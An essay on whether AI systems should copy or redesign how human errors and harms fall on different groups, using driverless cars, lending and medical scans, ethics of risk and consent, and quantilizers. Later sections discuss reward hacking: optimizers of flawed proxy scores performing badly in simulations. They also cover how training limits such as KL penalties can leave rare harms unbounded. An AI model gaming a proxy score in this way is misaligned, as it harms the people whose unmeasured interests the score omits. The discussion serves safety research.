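# Should AI systems reproduce the distribution of human errors or redesign it?

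## How an AI system comes to have a distribution of errors

People who drive taxis, mark exams, read X-rays or approve loans make mistakes that affect some people more than others. Doctors miss a disease more often in certain patients, and drivers injure certain kinds of road user more often. An AI system that takes over such a task also makes mistakes, so it has its own *distribution of errors*: the way its mistakes, and the harm they cause, are spread across the people affected. Its designers can aim to reproduce the human pattern or try to change it. Which they should do by default is a question about fairness and authority, but the answer also depends largely on how the systems work.

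Driverless taxis, for example, now make trips that a person would have driven not long ago. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, offered driverless rides in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 of these rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Since October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to hail a Waymo car through an app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

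For automated cars, the *level of error* is the total or average amount of harm, whoever bears it. The *distribution* is how that harm divides among pedestrians, cyclists, passengers and everyone else. Public debate tends to confuse the two, because "safer than a human driver" sounds like a claim about both. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, separate them with a deliberately extreme example in which total deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also borrow a less contrived example from the researcher Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thought the public might reject this even though it saves 900 lives on balance. In both examples the level improves, and the objection is only to the distribution.

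Ordinary choices about how an automated car drives change the distribution of its errors. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a car whose position in its lane favours trucks over small cars. No single trip looks any different, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and risk would have passed from the first group to the second "without anyone's consent". The effect can also be large. In the simulations of *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), planning software that weighed the risk to each road user increased the risk to its own car by 7.5% to 8.7% and thereby cut the risk to the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. These are estimated risks in simulated traffic, not injuries, but they suggest that a manufacturer's design choices determine how risk is distributed even if the manufacturer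 never considered it.

### Three routes from people to machines

An AI system more often picks up its pattern of errors from records of what people did, said or preferred than from its designers, few of whom specify one. It can pick up the pattern from these records in three ways.

*Imitation learning* means training a system to predict and repeat what people did in recorded cases. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers log a human operator at work, pair each situation with the action the operator took, and adjust the system until its actions match the operator's as closely as possible. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as ordinary function fitting. The resulting rule for turning situations into actions is called a *policy*. The method is old for the field, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes one of the earliest examples, ALVINN,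 which used a small neural network to follow lanes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, stress that such a system is generally not meant to outperform the expert it copies. If the expert is flawed, the flaws go into the data and the system may repeat them, particularly in unusual situations. This does not always happen, because some newer methods try to correct a poor demonstrator, and others infer the goal behind the demonstrations and pursue that instead.

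*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is the route that matters most for chatbots. It starts from a language model that has already learned to continue human text and to answer questions. People then compare pairs of its answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a book-length account of this recipe. The standard assumption, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, is that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

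P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability: equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, engineers do not let the language model chase its scores without limit. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

as in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025). The *base policy* is the human-like behaviour from which training began. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. Human patterns therefore get in twice, through the text and examples behind the base policy and through the choices of whoever did the comparing. They are not the only influence. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, as Lambert notes, and another part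 rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

The remaining route applies to decision systems that learn from files such as loan applications, exam scripts and medical scans. Each file has a *label*, the recorded answer that the system learns to predict. A label may be a past human judgement or a later outcome, and the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats these as different forms of automation. Essay-marking software that learns from teachers' marks learns to mark as they did, while a lending system that learns from repayment histories predicts repayment, whatever the loan officers thought. A teacher's unfair mark therefore enters the essay-marking software's training data as the correct answer, and the software counts as accurate when it reproduces that mark.

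Outcome labels remove that problem, but they do not spread the errors evenly either. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives an example. Suppose that 80% of the people in one postal district pay their bills late, and a company therefore refuses loans to the whole district. The statistic is true, but the rule wrongly refuses the 20% who pay on time, all of whom live in the same district.

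### Errors compared with what?

An error is a departure from the right decision. In driving, hardly anyone disputes that the right result is that nobody gets hurt, but the right decision on a loan or an exam is much harder to identify. The usual tool is an error profile, a table that counts the people who wrongly got a favourable decision and the people who wrongly got an unfavourable one. Ideally, the table would compare the system's decisions with those that are right from society's point of view. Decision-makers rarely know what those are, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that they would not need a proxy if they did. In practice they compare the system's decisions with the labels, so the error profile can be no more accurate than the labels are.

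People can thus disagree about what the right decision is and about how errors should be distributed. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that algorithmic fairness, the field that tests automated decisions for bias, is really concerned with the distribution of errors. No real system gives everyone exactly what they ought to get under a theory of justice, so one must also ask whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. They imagine a class in which every student deserves a B, and a teacher who gives a C to everyone in one small group. The level of error is low but its distribution is bad, and a measure of the overall spread may hardly register the problem, so one has to compare the group with the rest of the class to see it. They also imagine a bank clerk who decides every loan by tossing a coin, which produces many errors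 but doesn't burden one group more than another.

Hertweck and colleagues offer this as their own interpretation of the field, which has no agreed definition of fairness. It can be useful even to readers who don't accept it as a definition, because people who agree entirely about who deserves a B, or a loan, can still disagree about who should bear the mistakes.

### One car and four designs

The table illustrates the disagreement with invented numbers for two groups of equal size, pedestrians and people in cars. It shows harms to each group per 100 million miles with human drivers and with four versions of an automated car.

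| | People on foot | People in cars | Total | Share borne by people on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60% |
| Option A: keeps the human shares | 3 | 2 | 5 | 60% |
| Option B: least total harm | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0% |
| Option C: equal risk | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 50% |
| Option D: least total that leaves neither group worse off | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 17% |

Every option cuts total harm roughly in half, and the best and worst totals differ by only 0.7. The options differ more in who is harmed. Harm to pedestrians ranges from 0 to 3, and harm to people in cars ranges from 2 to 4.5. Option B has the lowest total, but it is also the only design that leaves any group worse off than human drivers did, raising harm to people in cars from 4 to 4.5. Moving from Option D to Option B harms 0.8 fewer pedestrians and 0.5 more people in cars.

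The conflict exists because the table is based on the assumption that engineers must make trade-offs. If they could build a car with 0 harms to people on foot and 2 to people in cars, Options A, B and D would no longer be appealing, and only someone who valued equal risk for its own sake would hesitate to choose the new design. Real crash data are messier, and whether actual designs involve such trade-offs is an empirical question.

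### What "human-level" leaves open

Requiring a machine to perform at "human level" does not settle the choice, because the phrase has at least three meanings. It may mean the same total harm, in which case a car that harmed 10 people on foot and nobody in cars would qualify. It may mean the same shares of harm, in which case Option A qualifies, but so does a car that harms 12 and 8 and is twice as dangerous as the drivers it replaced. Or it may mean the same risk for each group, 6 and 4. If those two figures are treated as maximums, Options A, C and D qualify and Option B does not. The British safety charity RoSPA raised a related concern when it told the UK government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers risk masking important differences.

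The *human baseline* is the error rate of the people who do the task now, in total and for each group, and it depends on which people are counted. In 2022 the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland considered three standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 set careful and competent drivers as the minimum standard. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that average drivers include the distracted, the impaired and the drunk. Its draft principles therefore call for comparison data from drivers who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the rules.

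Even with the right group of human drivers, the comparison can mislead if the vehicles and driving conditions differ. Koopman and Widen describe comparing a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather with an average driver in a 12-year-old vehicle, whose record includes snow, twilight and dangerous secondary roads. Some of the automated car's advantage would then come from the weather. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies by a factor of about five with the type of road alone.

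Researchers who test AI models have to choose which people to compare them with, and their choices differ widely. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in planning experiments, the baseline for each task is the best attempt by any of the experts who tried it, and these experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model could be well above human level by one of these standards and well below it by the other. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) conclude that claims of human-level performance depend on the benchmark and the sample of people, and they propose calibrating scores against the population of the whole world. This would help establish how well a model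 performs relative to people, but not who is affected when it fails.

The choice of baseline can change which design counts as keeping the human distribution. Suppose careful drivers harm 3 people on foot and 3 in cars (these numbers are also invented). Each group then bears half the harm, so Option C now preserves the human distribution and Option A departs from it. Option D left nobody worse off than average drivers did, but it harms 4 people in cars, compared with 3 for careful drivers.

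### Three positions

Nobody in this debate objects to reducing injuries or wrong refusals, but people disagree about who should benefit from the reduction and who should bear the harms that remain.

One position, *anchoring*, is that designers should take the human distribution as the default, as in Option A, and should have to justify any departure from it. Another, *reallocation*, is that they should deliberately change who bears the remaining errors, to achieve either the least total harm (Option B) or equal risk (Option C). The third, the *no-group-worse-off rule*, is that a machine may lower anyone's risk but may not raise any group's risk above its human baseline. Option D causes the least total harm of the designs that follow this rule.

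Policy documents do not always distinguish between these. The UK draft would require cars to avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group of road users. This is weaker than the no-group-worse-off rule, since it seems to allow a proportionate increase. A 2020 European Commission ethics report, summarised by Koopman and Widen, recommends that no category of road user face an increased risk of harm and that automated vehicles adapt their behaviour to redress existing inequalities in risk. With average drivers as the baseline, Option C satisfies both recommendations. Option B does more for pedestrians, who start with the higher risk, but violates the first recommendation.

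## The case for keeping the human distribution: legitimacy and consent

The best case for anchoring is about who has the right to change the present pattern of errors, and it does not depend on that pattern being fair. If a manufacturer chooses Option B from the invented table above, the design with the least total harm, some car passengers will suffer injuries they would have avoided under the old pattern, because an engineering team preferred a different one. Even if the new pattern is better, one can still ask who authorised the team to choose it.

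### Where the existing pattern gets its authority

The way road risk is spread today is the result of many separate decisions. Legislatures set speed limits, councils paint crossings, courts decide who was at fault, and drivers form their own habits. A cyclist who thinks a junction is dangerous can complain to the council, vote to replace it, or sue after a crash. These remedies are slow, but they are open to the people who bear the risk. A carmaker can choose a lane position or braking distance without going through any of these processes. Its choice also affects far more people than one driver's habits do, because a software update can change how an entire fleet drives around cyclists overnight.

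The law has long had a presumption against shifting losses from one person to another. In *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes stated the principle that "loss from accident must lie where it falls". He noted that the state could instead insure all its citizens against accidents, or make whoever caused an injury pay for it regardless of fault. But he reported the prevailing view that the state's slow and costly machinery should not be used "unless some clear benefit is to be derived from disturbing the status quo". Anchoring adopts this burden of proof, so whoever wants to move harm from one group to another has to show what good it will do.

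However, Holmes's principle covers only accidents, by which he meant harm that a person could not fairly have been expected to foresee. A rider whose quiet horse bolts in the street is not liable, but one who takes an unruly horse into a crowded place to break it in may well be. A developer with a table of error rates for each group is more like the second rider. Under Option A, the manufacturer knows in advance that its cars will harm about 3 pedestrians per 100 million miles, so it can't call those injuries accidents in Holmes's sense merely because human drivers harmed pedestrians in the same proportion. Holmes was also discussing who should pay after an injury, while the dispute over AI systems is largely about who should face the risk beforehand. His argument supports a presumption against upheaval without clear benefit, but it doesn't justify reproducing a pattern of harm that the developer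 has measured.

A more damaging objection is that the baseline is an accident of history. Parliaments passed laws on speed and fault, but none voted that pedestrians should bear 60% of the harm. That share resulted from those laws combined with street widths, car shapes and the number of drunk drivers. In medicine or lending, the pattern may owe even more to habit and tiredness. A court can review one wrongful loan refusal but may never see the pattern across thousands. Some patterns also persist despite the law, so there is no legal authority for a machine to reproduce them.

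The argument from legitimacy is weaker if nobody deliberately chose the existing distribution of errors, but it still holds. Nobody approved the developer's preferred distribution either, and the people who live with the existing one can at least still correct it.

A developer that copies the human pattern is also making a choice. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it, and looks for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. A human driver usually has all three roles, since the person choosing the speed also wants to arrive and may die in a crash. The company behind a driverless car decides and profits, while its engineers face little of the physical danger. Copying human error rates doesn't change that, but it does limit the company's discretion, because outsiders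 can check the result against a record that the company did not write. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument, though it would apply equally to a redistribution that a legislature had ordered and published.

AI developers have begun to make a related argument about their own authority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Models are instead supposed to follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Where nobody has specified what to do, they follow defaults, which are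 meant to make their behaviour predictable and which users can often override. A model acting on someone's behalf should consider factors such as whether an action is reversible and whether it would be a bad surprise.

None of this is an instruction to behave as people ordinarily do. The defaults are OpenAI's best guess at what users want, and they include standards of truthfulness and objectivity that plenty of people fail to meet. The passages about mistakes don't concern their distribution either. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, such as avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. These would make errors fewer or less harmful, whichever users they affect. OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes*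 (2026) mention a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, along with clearer guidance on false premises. The documents show that OpenAI is wary of imposing its own morality, but it would be a stretch to read them as endorsing anchoring.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

Another argument for anchoring is that people have in some sense agreed to live with the mistakes of human drivers and doctors, but not with a redesigned pattern of mistakes. The strength of this argument depends on what "agreed" means. *Actual consent* is a decision to accept a risk, such as signing a form before surgery. *Tacit consent* is agreement that others infer from conduct, such as continuing to use the roads. *Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to if asked under fair conditions.

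Requiring actual consent from everyone exposed to a risk is far too demanding. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that it would give every resident of a town a veto over anyone else driving there. Any resident could also stop a neighbour from heating a house with coal, since the smoke carries some risk to health. The human distribution fails this standard, as do all four designs in the table. Many of the people harmed by human error, such as a child on the pavement, never agreed to the risk.

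Tacit consent looks more promising. John Locke thought that merely travelling on a highway showed consent to a government's laws. But conduct is poor evidence of consent when the person had no reasonable way to refuse. Buying a car and passing a driving test can reasonably count as accepting ordinary traffic, but people who cannot drive still have to cross the street, and a patient with only one hospital in reach has to accept its doctors. In the invented table, pedestrians bear 60% of the harm, though there is less reason to think they consented. Even drivers who have accepted the risks that other drivers impose have not obviously accepted the same risks from a company's fleet.

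This leaves hypothetical consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares two well-known versions, both of which imagine people choosing the rules of a society before they know what position they will have in it. John Rawls assumed that they would have no idea how likely each position was, and concluded that they would choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed that they would consider themselves equally likely to be anyone in the society, and concluded that they would choose the one with the highest average welfare.

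The two theories can be applied to the table if all the harms are assumed to be equally severe. The groups are of equal size, so Harsanyi's choosers would take Option B, which has the lowest total. Rawls's choosers would take Option C, because its worse-off group suffers 2.6 harms, compared with 3 under Option A, 4.0 under Option D and 4.5 under Option B. Neither would take Option A, which keeps the human shares. This is only an illustration, because both theories were meant for the order of a whole society, not the settings of a car. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that they help much with risks in existing societies, where people are not ignorant of their own position as these choosers are. Still, a defender of anchoring who appeals to hypothetical consent needs some other account of what people would choose, and it is hard to see why they would choose the existing shares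 for their own sake.

### Risks that people exchange

If consent is too hard to find, perhaps it is enough that people impose similar risks on one another. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, built a theory of legal liability on this idea. He argues that accident victims have a right to compensation when their injury came from a *nonreciprocal* risk, one greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they imposed in return. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot, so they can recover their losses if the plane crashes on them. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other anything for a collision unless one of them was negligent. Fletcher writes that "if we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving," because drivers also impose similar risks on one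 another.

The underlying principle is that everyone has a right to as much security from risk as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Fletcher contrasted this with the rival view that a victim cannot recover damages if the risk was reasonable, meaning that its benefits to society outweighed its harms. The rival view would suit a manufacturer defending Option B, because under it only the total matters.

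Fletcher's theory of reciprocal risk supports keeping the human distribution in driving, because it offers a reason why ordinary driving errors may be tolerable even though nobody agreed to them. Drivers endanger one another roughly equally, but pedestrians pose very little danger to cars, so reciprocity justifies harm to pedestrians least. The justification is weaker still for driverless cars, even if they reproduce human crash rates exactly, because the company that runs them does not walk or drive among the people it endangers. The idea hardly applies outside traffic, since exam candidates don't expose examiners to a risk of unfair marks and patients can't misdiagnose their doctors.

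Fletcher also did not think that unequal risks had to stop. He wrote that society may often need them, and that it then owes compensation to the people it injures. In his view, a manufacturer could therefore depart from the human distribution of risk without wronging anybody, provided it paid those who suffered from more than their fair share of risk.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason behind reciprocity and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. The first weakens the case for anchoring AI errors to human ones. A driver who fails to see a cyclist at dusk may have had little chance of doing better, but if a car with good sensors could easily see the same cyclist, the failure is not excused because people usually miss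 cyclists at dusk.

Hansson starts from the benefits. He assumes that each person has a right, though not an absolute one, to be free of risks that others impose, and asks when overriding that right is permissible. He reaches his answer, which he first set out in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), after a series of attempts.

1. A person may face a risk if somebody gains more than the risk costs. This would allow one person's safety to be sold for another person's profit.
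2. A person may face a risk only if her own gain is greater. This protects her, but it would stop nearly all traffic, because she gets nothing from a stranger's drive across town.
3. A shared practice will also do, if several people face the same risk and she gains from the practice overall. Driving becomes permissible, since she may drive too. But people can still exchange only like for like.
4. The exchange may run through a whole social system of risk-taking, as long as the system works to her advantage. She can then live near a factory whose products she never buys, while people near another factory put up with the fumes from making something that she does buy.
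5. The system must also be equitable. Without this condition, a society could give all the dangerous work to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

Hansson proposes the fifth rule, which requires a reason that takes the exposed person's own position into account. A risk analyst who adds up costs and benefits needs to show only that a risk is worth taking for someone or other. Hansson illustrates the difference with a gas leak at a chemical factory. Sending in a repairman would give him a 90% chance of dying, while venting the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, or 10 expected deaths. Sending the repairman would lead to fewer expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to do so because of what it would do to that one man.

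This is a serious objection to designs that minimise total harm by concentrating it on a few people, but it only partly supports anchoring. Most people at least get something from existing traffic, and a developer who moves risk onto one group and offers it nothing in return breaks the terms of the exchange. But the human distribution can also fail to be "equitable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an equitable system might have to remove, or compensate for, inequalities that come from disease and disability. If human drivers hit wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians, Hansson's rule would give a reason to change that pattern, not to preserve it. The previous section described people in a postal district who pay on time but are refused credit because most of their neighbours pay late. They get little from that credit system, so they seem to have a complaint even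 under the fourth rule.

### Keeping what already exists

Another defence of existing arrangements doesn't rely on consent or exchange. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping things of value even when something of greater value could replace them. He gave three grounds. People may value a particular thing as the thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it. They may value it because of its special relation to them. And he thought people should accept some things as given instead of trying to control them. The bias is not absolute, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection in which the essay appeared. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Harry (2007) in *The Truth in Conservatism* on the blog Crooked Timber, Cohen declined to say how much weight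 the bias should have against other considerations.

It is unclear whether an error rate is the kind of thing Cohen wanted to preserve. People may cherish a village doctor who has known their family for thirty years, and it could be right to keep the doctor even if software makes slightly better diagnoses. But they value the doctor, not any tendency the doctor has to miss heart disease in women. Software that replaced the doctor and copied that tendency would preserve the mistakes without the person they valued.

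Later work on Cohen's idea supports the same conclusion. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the case for conservation on psychological attachment, which people form even to things of fairly neutral value and which is painful to break. This could explain why losing a familiar practice hurts, but it hardly shows that anyone is attached to the distribution of that practice's failures, which most people have never seen. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge actions by their results can also explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as part of its value. A pattern of errors has a history, but that history rarely adds to its value.

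Cohen's third ground is the closest fit, since a community may reasonably accept some misfortunes as part of life. But once one company writes the software, it can set a rate that nobody could control when it depended on millions of separate drivers, so the rate is no longer simply a given.

### The reversal test

Strong attachment to existing arrangements is itself a reason for suspicion. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They cite a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose what they already had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service.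 Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. The two groups' needs are unlikely to have differed enough to explain these choices.

Bostrom and Ord wrote about proposals to enhance human intelligence, but they meant their test to apply more widely. Suppose the doctors at a hospital miss 10 of every 100 cancers in women under 50. The hospital buys scan-reading software with an adjustable threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but leads to more biopsies for healthy women.

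1. The manufacturer suggests a setting at which the software misses 8 cancers in 100. An opponent replies that this would be worse overall, because of the extra biopsies.
2. The test then asks about a change in the other direction. Would it be better to miss 12, since fewer healthy women would need biopsies? The opponent says that this would be worse too, because more women would die.
3. The opponent now has to hold that 10 is a local optimum, a point from which a small move either way makes things worse.
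4. A quantity like this can take a great many values, and few of them are likely to be local optima. It would be quite a coincidence if the doctors' habits had landed on one, so the opponent owes an explanation.
5. If none is forthcoming, there is reason to suspect that the opponent prefers 10 only because it is what the hospital has now.

The figure of 10 may not be a coincidence, because lawsuits over missed cancers and complaints about biopsies might have pushed the doctors towards a sensible balance. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument about evolution. They accept that natural selection has probably made the ratio of heart size to body size about right, but deny that the same holds for intelligence, partly because a larger brain once used up scarce food and food is now plentiful. The hospital's constraints may have changed too. If the doctors' balance reflected how little time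 they had for each scan, and the software can read every scan twice for almost no money, the old balance is a poor guide to the new one.

Another reply is that switching may be more trouble than it is worth. This may be true of replacing American units with the metric system, even though the metric system is probably better. Bostrom and Ord answer that the disruption happens once, while the benefits last. A hospital that is already replacing its human readers will also face much of this disruption whatever threshold it chooses. The difficulty of switching can therefore justify a gradual change, or a delay while the hospital finds more surgeons, but it seldom justifies keeping the old error rate permanently.

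To deal with transition costs, Bostrom and Ord propose a second version, the double reversal test. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and that people take a permanent gene therapy that cancels the effect. Years later the poison disappears. If people do nothing, they will become cleverer than they ever were. It would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this, so being cleverer must be acceptable. It is then hard to object to taking the therapy in a world that never had the poison.

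This version works less well on error rates. Suppose a scanner fault threatens to raise missed cancers from 10 to 12, so the hospital lowers the threshold to hold the rate at 10. Engineers later repair the fault, and the rate would fall to 8 if the threshold stayed where it was. Raising the threshold again would miss 2 more cancers but spare some healthy women a biopsy, so it is not absurd in the way that poisoning a reservoir is. The poison example works because nobody seems to lose when everyone recovers. Changing an error rate often helps some people at the expense of others, and the double reversal test provides no way to weigh their interests.

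The people who lose may reply that they had planned around the old arrangement. A family might have bought a small car because it seemed safe enough, or a student might have chosen subjects knowing how teachers marked them. Such expectations are legitimate if people had good reason to rely on the arrangement and gained no unfair advantage from it. This reply has some force, but it is not a reason to preserve the human shares, because people plan around their own chance of injury and rarely around their group's share of the total. A family in a small car that had counted on the human risk to people in cars has grounds to object to Option B, which raises that risk, but not to Option D, which leaves the risk unchanged while increasing their share of the harm from 40% to 83%. Expectations therefore support a limit on each group's risk, at least until people have had notice and time to make new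 plans.

Neither form of the reversal test applies to the argument about authority. Bostrom and Ord assess consequences, and they expressly allow that there may be other kinds of moral constraints. Someone who says the manufacturer lacks the authority to choose the threshold can admit that missing 8 cancers would be better than missing 10. This person objects to the manufacturer deciding alone, and the objection would no longer apply if a public body with the proper authority heard from the women concerned and chose 8.

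## The case for keeping close to human behaviour: predictability and limited harm

A public body entitled to choose a new pattern of errors could still choose badly. Nobody can write down everything that matters in driving or medicine, so the score that designers give a system to aim for always leaves something out. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why these omissions matter most when a system departs from familiar behaviour. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, the score was average speed, because faster traffic goes with shorter journeys when cars are driven roughly as people drive them. When a system maximised average speed, that correlation no longer held, and journeys took longer than under the human-like driving it started from.

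This suggests a defence of human-like behaviour that does not depend on consent or authority. People already live with the harms of ordinary driving and medical practice, including harms that no designer has thought to measure. A system that stays close to what people do can add only a limited amount of harm, and it will make the kinds of mistakes that people know how to watch for. The claim about limited harm can be stated precisely in mathematical terms.

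### A cap on the harm to every group

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a kind of system called a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* describes it, it is a compromise between imitating a person and chasing the highest score:

1. List the actions that people might take in a situation, with the probability of each. Call this distribution D.
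2. Rank the actions by score.
3. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of what people do, and discard the rest.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in the proportions in which people would choose them.

With q = 1 the system simply imitates people. As q shrinks towards 0, it comes to choose the highest-scoring action that anyone would ever take. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal definition and proves the property that matters here. The surviving actions used to account for a fraction q of the probability and now account for all of it, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. The discarded actions drop to zero, and an action on the borderline ends up somewhere in between. Writing Q for the quantilizer's distribution, every action *a* therefore satisfies

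Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / q

Now take any group *g*, and let C(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does to it, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by C(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm to *g* from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm to *g* from people

The designer does not need to know C, or even to have considered the group. The same inequality applies to truck drivers, wheelchair users and people no audit has ever counted separately.

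If people cause some harm once in 10,000 decisions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 1,000 with q = 0.1, and at most once in 100 with q = 0.01. The actual rate depends on where the harmful actions rank by score. With q = 0.1, the rate is zero if none of them are in the top tenth, stays at 1 in 10,000 if they are spread evenly across the ranking, and reaches 1 in 1,000 only if all of them are in the top tenth.

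The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the condition that harm can't be negative. Carey shows that if the score may overlook unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, no quantilizer has a guarantee; only plain imitation does. People's unmeasured good and bad effects might roughly cancel out, but selecting the top tenth could discard the good ones and multiply the bad ones by ten. A group that cares about the balance of its gains and losses therefore gets less protection than the formula seems to offer.

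Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing: 901 attempts at driving a car out of a valley, 3,835 at making a one-legged robot hop, and 380 games of pinball. Each system received a deliberately flawed score. Systems that maximised this score did badly at the real task in all three cases; the hopping robot, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over. Quantilizers beat these maximisers on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball, although pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee.

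The cap can also weaken when decisions are repeated, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an accident requires three unusual choices in a row, each of which people make independently 1 time in 100. People cause it once in a million sequences. A system that applies q = 0.1 to each choice separately could make each one 1 time in 10, and cause the accident once in a thousand sequences. To keep the tenfold cap, the designer has to rank whole courses of action instead of single steps, which is much harder when a trip involves thousands of steps.

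### Ceilings in proportion to present harm

The cap rules out the most alarming redistributions, in which a group that people rarely harm becomes the main victim, as with Koopman and Widen's fleet that kills only children at school buses. If human drivers harm 0.01 such children per 100 million miles (an invented figure), a quantilizer with q = 0.5 harms at most 0.02, however highly a flawed score rates running them over.

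But each group's ceiling is a multiple of the error rate it already suffers, so the patients whom doctors already treat worst get the least protection from the system's errors. Suppose doctors wrongly refuse treatment to 1 in 1,000 patients in one group and 1 in 100,000 in another. With q = 0.1, the ceilings are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Among 100,000 patients in each group, the system could add 900 wrong refusals in the first and only 9 in the second.

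The cap also does not preserve the human shares of errors. Wrong refusals in the first group could fall to zero while those in the second rose tenfold, and the system would still be within its limits. So a quantilizer is not quite anchoring as defined earlier, and it is much more permissive than the no-group-worse-off rule, which would set each group's ceiling at its human rate. It is better thought of as protection against disaster that still allows large increases in lesser harms.

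### Why the usual training penalty allows more

Developers of language models use a close relative of the quantilizer called *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes *n* answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the best. An answer can't win unless it is among the *n*, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its chance of appearing in a single draw. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an exact formula, from which the same limit follows. If F is the chance that a random answer scores no higher than answer *y*, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower, then

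P(*y* wins) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ ≤ *n* × (F − F⁻) = *n* × P(*y* in a single draw)

Choosing the best of 10 thus gives every group the same tenfold ceiling as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

The KL penalty in RLHF sounds as if it should do the same job, but it limits an average, and an average can hide a very large change in something rare. Suppose an outcome has probability *p* under the base policy and training raises it to *x*. The cheapest way of doing this leaves everything else in its old proportions, and costs

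KL = *x* ln(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*))

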